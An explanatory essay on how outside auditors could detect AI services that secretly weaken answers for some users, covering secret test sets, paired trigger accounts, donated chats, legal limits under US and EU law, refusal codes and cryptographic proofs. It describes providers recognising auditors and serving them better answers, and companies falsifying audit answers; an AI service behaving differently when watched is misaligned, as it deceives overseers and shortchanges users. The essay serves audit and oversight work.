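Twenty known outcomes would expose the lender's two changes only about 10 percent of the time, but would expose 40 changes 88 percent of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed an audit that forces a dishonest company to falsify more. The lender has to decide on a much larger set of applications, and the regulator scores a secret selection of them. The regulator fetches those decisions using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which ones it took. In a random selection of 400, chance can easily widen the gap by five points, so a lender that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to leave a generous margin.

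Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied auditors who already know roughly what the right answers are. They proved that a company that knows the auditor's answer key can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor could have failed the company without testing it. An auditor should therefore keep the questions and answer key private until the test is over.

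Secrecy helped only partly in the experiments, which used employment records and photographs of celebrities. Companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. Larger tests, with up to 5,000 questions, eventually prevented this for smile recognition, but not for the harder tasks. Falsified answers about smiles are easier to detect because honest models give very similar answers.

A provider can hide silent degradation more easily than the lender can hide unequal treatment. To fake equal treatment, the lender has to get some decisions wrong, and an auditor who knows the right ones may notice. An AI service that lifts its limit for an auditor gives only good answers, so checking them against an answer key cannot reveal the degradation. The auditor therefore has to treat being recognised as the suspected trigger. They could send the same tasks from an account the provider knows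 is an auditor's and from others that look ordinary. If the known account gets better answers, and the gap is larger than the differences within control pairs, the provider's official test results do not describe its normal service.

### Natural requests, donated chats and shared audits

The ordinary-looking accounts have to be convincing. An auditor can word each request differently, in the untidy way that people write, and spread the requests over several days and established accounts. The main expense is labour, since writing 300 scripts with planted faults at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, but this doesn't put any real person's privacy at risk. The two requests in a pair can no longer be identical, so the auditor should choose at random which version gets the trigger.

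Invented users still have no real history, but volunteers can donate theirs. In data donation, they give researchers a copy of what a service showed them, either by exporting it or by installing a browser extension that records it. Researchers at New York University used an extension to collect the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. For AI systems, the WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and gathered about a million. Zhu and colleagues took test prompts from WildChat. Because the collection is public, a provider could learn to recognise prompts from it, so an audit would need fresh donations.

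A conversation donated by a volunteer shows the answer that person received, which may be a weakened one. The auditor can resend the request from a neutral account on the same day and have someone judge both answers blind. If the volunteers' answers are consistently worse, something about their accounts or earlier conversations is probably the cause.

The main drawback of donation is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and relatives who never agreed to take part. Deleting names and workplaces protects them, but may also delete the detail that triggers the degradation, such as the name of a rival AI company. Volunteers are also unlikely to include anyone affected by a narrow limit. The original limit on Fable 5, for example, targeted a small number of organisations, whose staff are rarely free to donate their employer's code.

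Many auditors who send a few requests each are harder to recognise than one who sends thousands. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend pooling observations, and mention a study of Uber's surge prices that used 43 accounts. Ten auditors with 60 pairs each would have 600 in total if they could agree on tasks and scoring.

One of the ten auditors might secretly work for the provider, a threat that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses. If nine auditors find that success fell by ten points and the tenth reports a rise of 50, the average fall is only four points, but the median is still ten. The proposed system also checks each auditor's new results against earlier rounds. Protecting privacy can make fraud easier. In some surveys, participants add random noise to their reports so that nobody can identify them, but according to the paper, fake participants can then shift the totals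 at will.

### Contracts, bans and American law

Many of these methods may break a provider's rules. OpenAI's terms, for example, have long forbidden people to extract ChatGPT's output automatically. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that AI companies' documents often claimed to support independent research without stating when testing would break the usage policy. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers could not count on that. After an artist accused Midjourney's image generator of "visual plagiarism", the company updated its terms to threaten such researchers with suspension or legal action.

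Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise a safe harbour, meaning that they would neither sue people who do safety research in good faith nor suspend their accounts. Existing safe harbours covered only security research. The proposal would remove a deterrent to research, but if researchers have to register their accounts to gain protection, the provider learns which accounts to spare from silent degradation. A university could instead hold the list and identify an account only after the provider had banned it.

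In the United States, the fear of prosecution has eased. In 2016, Sandvig and other researchers sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the computer-crime law that had made them wary of sock puppets. They wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plan was not criminal.

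That ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned prosecution. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database, the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly, but it left open whether contract terms can ever matter. Two months later, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers who had been collecting donated advertisements. It said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had chosen to install the extension. An AI provider could end an audit in the same way without going to court.

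### What European law reaches

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is aimed at shadow bans, and it helped Danny Mekić win his case against X. The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store material that users supply. If a service ranks a user's material lower or otherwise restricts its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, the service must give the user clear and specific reasons.

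Leerssen (2023) argued that regulators can distinguish demotion from ordinary ranking by defining demotion as a later adjustment to a post's relevance score. A similar definition for AI services would cover the original limit on Fable 5 but not the one on Fable 5.2, because only the Fable 5 limit adjusted the answers of a finished model.

Article 17 itself probably does not cover weakened answers. ChatGPT may not be a hosting service. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that it fitted any of the Act's three main categories. Even if ChatGPT were a hosting service, Article 17 concerns information that the user provided, and the model produces the answer. Article 14, which requires services to list restrictions in their terms, uses the same wording about user-provided information, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter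 III*. Someone whose medical answer lost its warning could not easily use either article to demand an explanation.

The rules on data access are more promising, but they apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated. The threshold for designation is about 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December 2026 researchers cannot yet use the rules for ChatGPT, and the rules do not cover Claude.

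It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests that the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, for example, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. That argument matters for silent degradation because many weakened answers would involve no web search.

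Article 40, whose text is in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, provides three kinds of access:

- Regulators can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. For ChatGPT, this might include the router.
- Vetted researchers can obtain internal data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.
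- Other researchers who meet some of these conditions can use data that is already public on the service. Private conversations are not.

A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how often its router sends health questions to a smaller model in each EU country. Outside tests could give only a poor estimate of this. A study of whether rival AI developers get weaker help would be harder to justify as research on systemic risk. OpenAI would have 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) sets up a portal for these requests, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder the research.

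Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Even with access, researchers depend on the company to supply accurate data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta had given them through an official sharing programme.

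The EU's AI Act applies to more companies, including Anthropic, but does not require a provider to tell users that an answer is weaker than usual. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and must give businesses that build on a general-purpose model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. That information could include a limit like the one on Fable 5.2. The Commission can demand documents and have independent experts evaluate a model through its API or source code, so it could compare restricted and unrestricted versions where both exist. Users and academic researchers cannot order such an evaluation.

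### Anthropic's refusal codes

Anthropic has disclosed more since June, though no legal order required it. Its guide for API customers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five codes for why a classifier declined a request. They cover cybersecurity, biology, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, other harms and, under the code "frontier_llm", help with developing competing AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this last code. Some refusals have no code.

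In three of the categories, including "frontier_llm", Anthropic charges for a request even if a classifier refuses it before the model has written anything. It does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and it chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it measured "low volumes of false positives" in them. Half or more of the flags could still be wrong. If a classifier flags 300 of a million requests and 150 of those are harmless, false positives make up only 0.015 percent of all requests but half of all flags.

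Auditors can now measure part of this themselves. If 300 ordinary machine-learning requests produced no "frontier_llm" codes, the false-positive rate for similar requests would probably be below 1 percent. Auditors would have to pay for any refusals they received, and repeated refusals might draw Anthropic's attention.

When the API switches to another model after a refusal, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker at the point of the switch. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send further messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies include the model's name but no marker, because no model refused those messages. An auditor who searched only for markers would attribute the weaker model's later answers to Fable 5.

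A code appears only when a classifier stops a request. The hidden limit in June let the model finish its answer, so under the current system an answer limited that way would be labelled Fable 5, end normally and have no code. The codes are good evidence that Anthropic now discloses many of its restrictions, but they can't rule out undisclosed ones.

### Logs, inspectors and proofs

Stronger evidence would have to cover completed answers as well as refusals.

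| Evidence | What it could prove | What it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed log | Nobody has altered the record since the provider sealed it | Whether the record was true to begin with |
| Inspection by a trusted third party | Which rules existed on the day, and often why staff added them | Anything the provider withheld or added later |
| A cryptographic proof | A particular model and set of instructions produced this answer | Whether that model or those instructions are any good |
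| Secure hardware | A server was running particular software | Flaws in the chip, and harmful rules that nobody noticed in the software |

A useful log would record, for every answer, the model, hidden instructions, classifier flags, reasoning limit and any edits by an output filter. The provider could keep the instructions private and give each user a hash of them, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the answers to the neutral and trigger requests in a paired test came with the same hash, and the provider reported it honestly, the hidden instructions were the same. The provider would have to hash personal material such as memory separately, because otherwise every user's code would differ.

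The provider could seal the log by publishing a single hash of each day's entries. If it rewrote an old entry after a complaint, the log would no longer match the published hash. Sealing takes little effort, but detailed logs of private conversations are a privacy risk, and sealing would not stop a provider from recording false entries in the first place.

An inspector can check more than the provider's entries. With access to the servers, they could send the same requests to the restricted service and to the model without its safeguards, which would supply the reference that outsiders lack. They could also read internal messages to find out whether a limit was deliberate, as journalists did at Twitter. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described giving government testers in Britain and the United States versions of their models without some safeguards, though the purpose was to find security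 weaknesses. Inspection is expensive, and the public has to trust an inspector who usually can't publish the details. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a provider to prepare an undegraded version for the inspector to test.

A zero-knowledge proof removes some of that need for trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from a given input, without revealing the weights. This would settle which model gave the answer, something model-identity tests can only estimate. But the proofs require a lot of computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Godinot and colleagues point out that such methods usually need the provider's active cooperation.

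Secure hardware is much faster. A special chip computes a fingerprint of the software that a server loads and signs it with a secret key, and the user's device checks the signature before sending anything. Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones, and it publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever can physically reach the server, which in an audit is the provider. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could extract signing keys from Intel's secure hardware.

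Both kinds of proof also have to cover the whole service, because a proof about the model alone would not show whether a router had chosen the weaker of two approved models or a filter had deleted a paragraph from the answer. If the proof covered the router and filter too, inspectors could look for a rule that weakened certain answers, but they could not find a weakness in the model's weights by reading code. The limit on Fable 5.2 would pass every such check, because the limited model is the one Anthropic says it serves.
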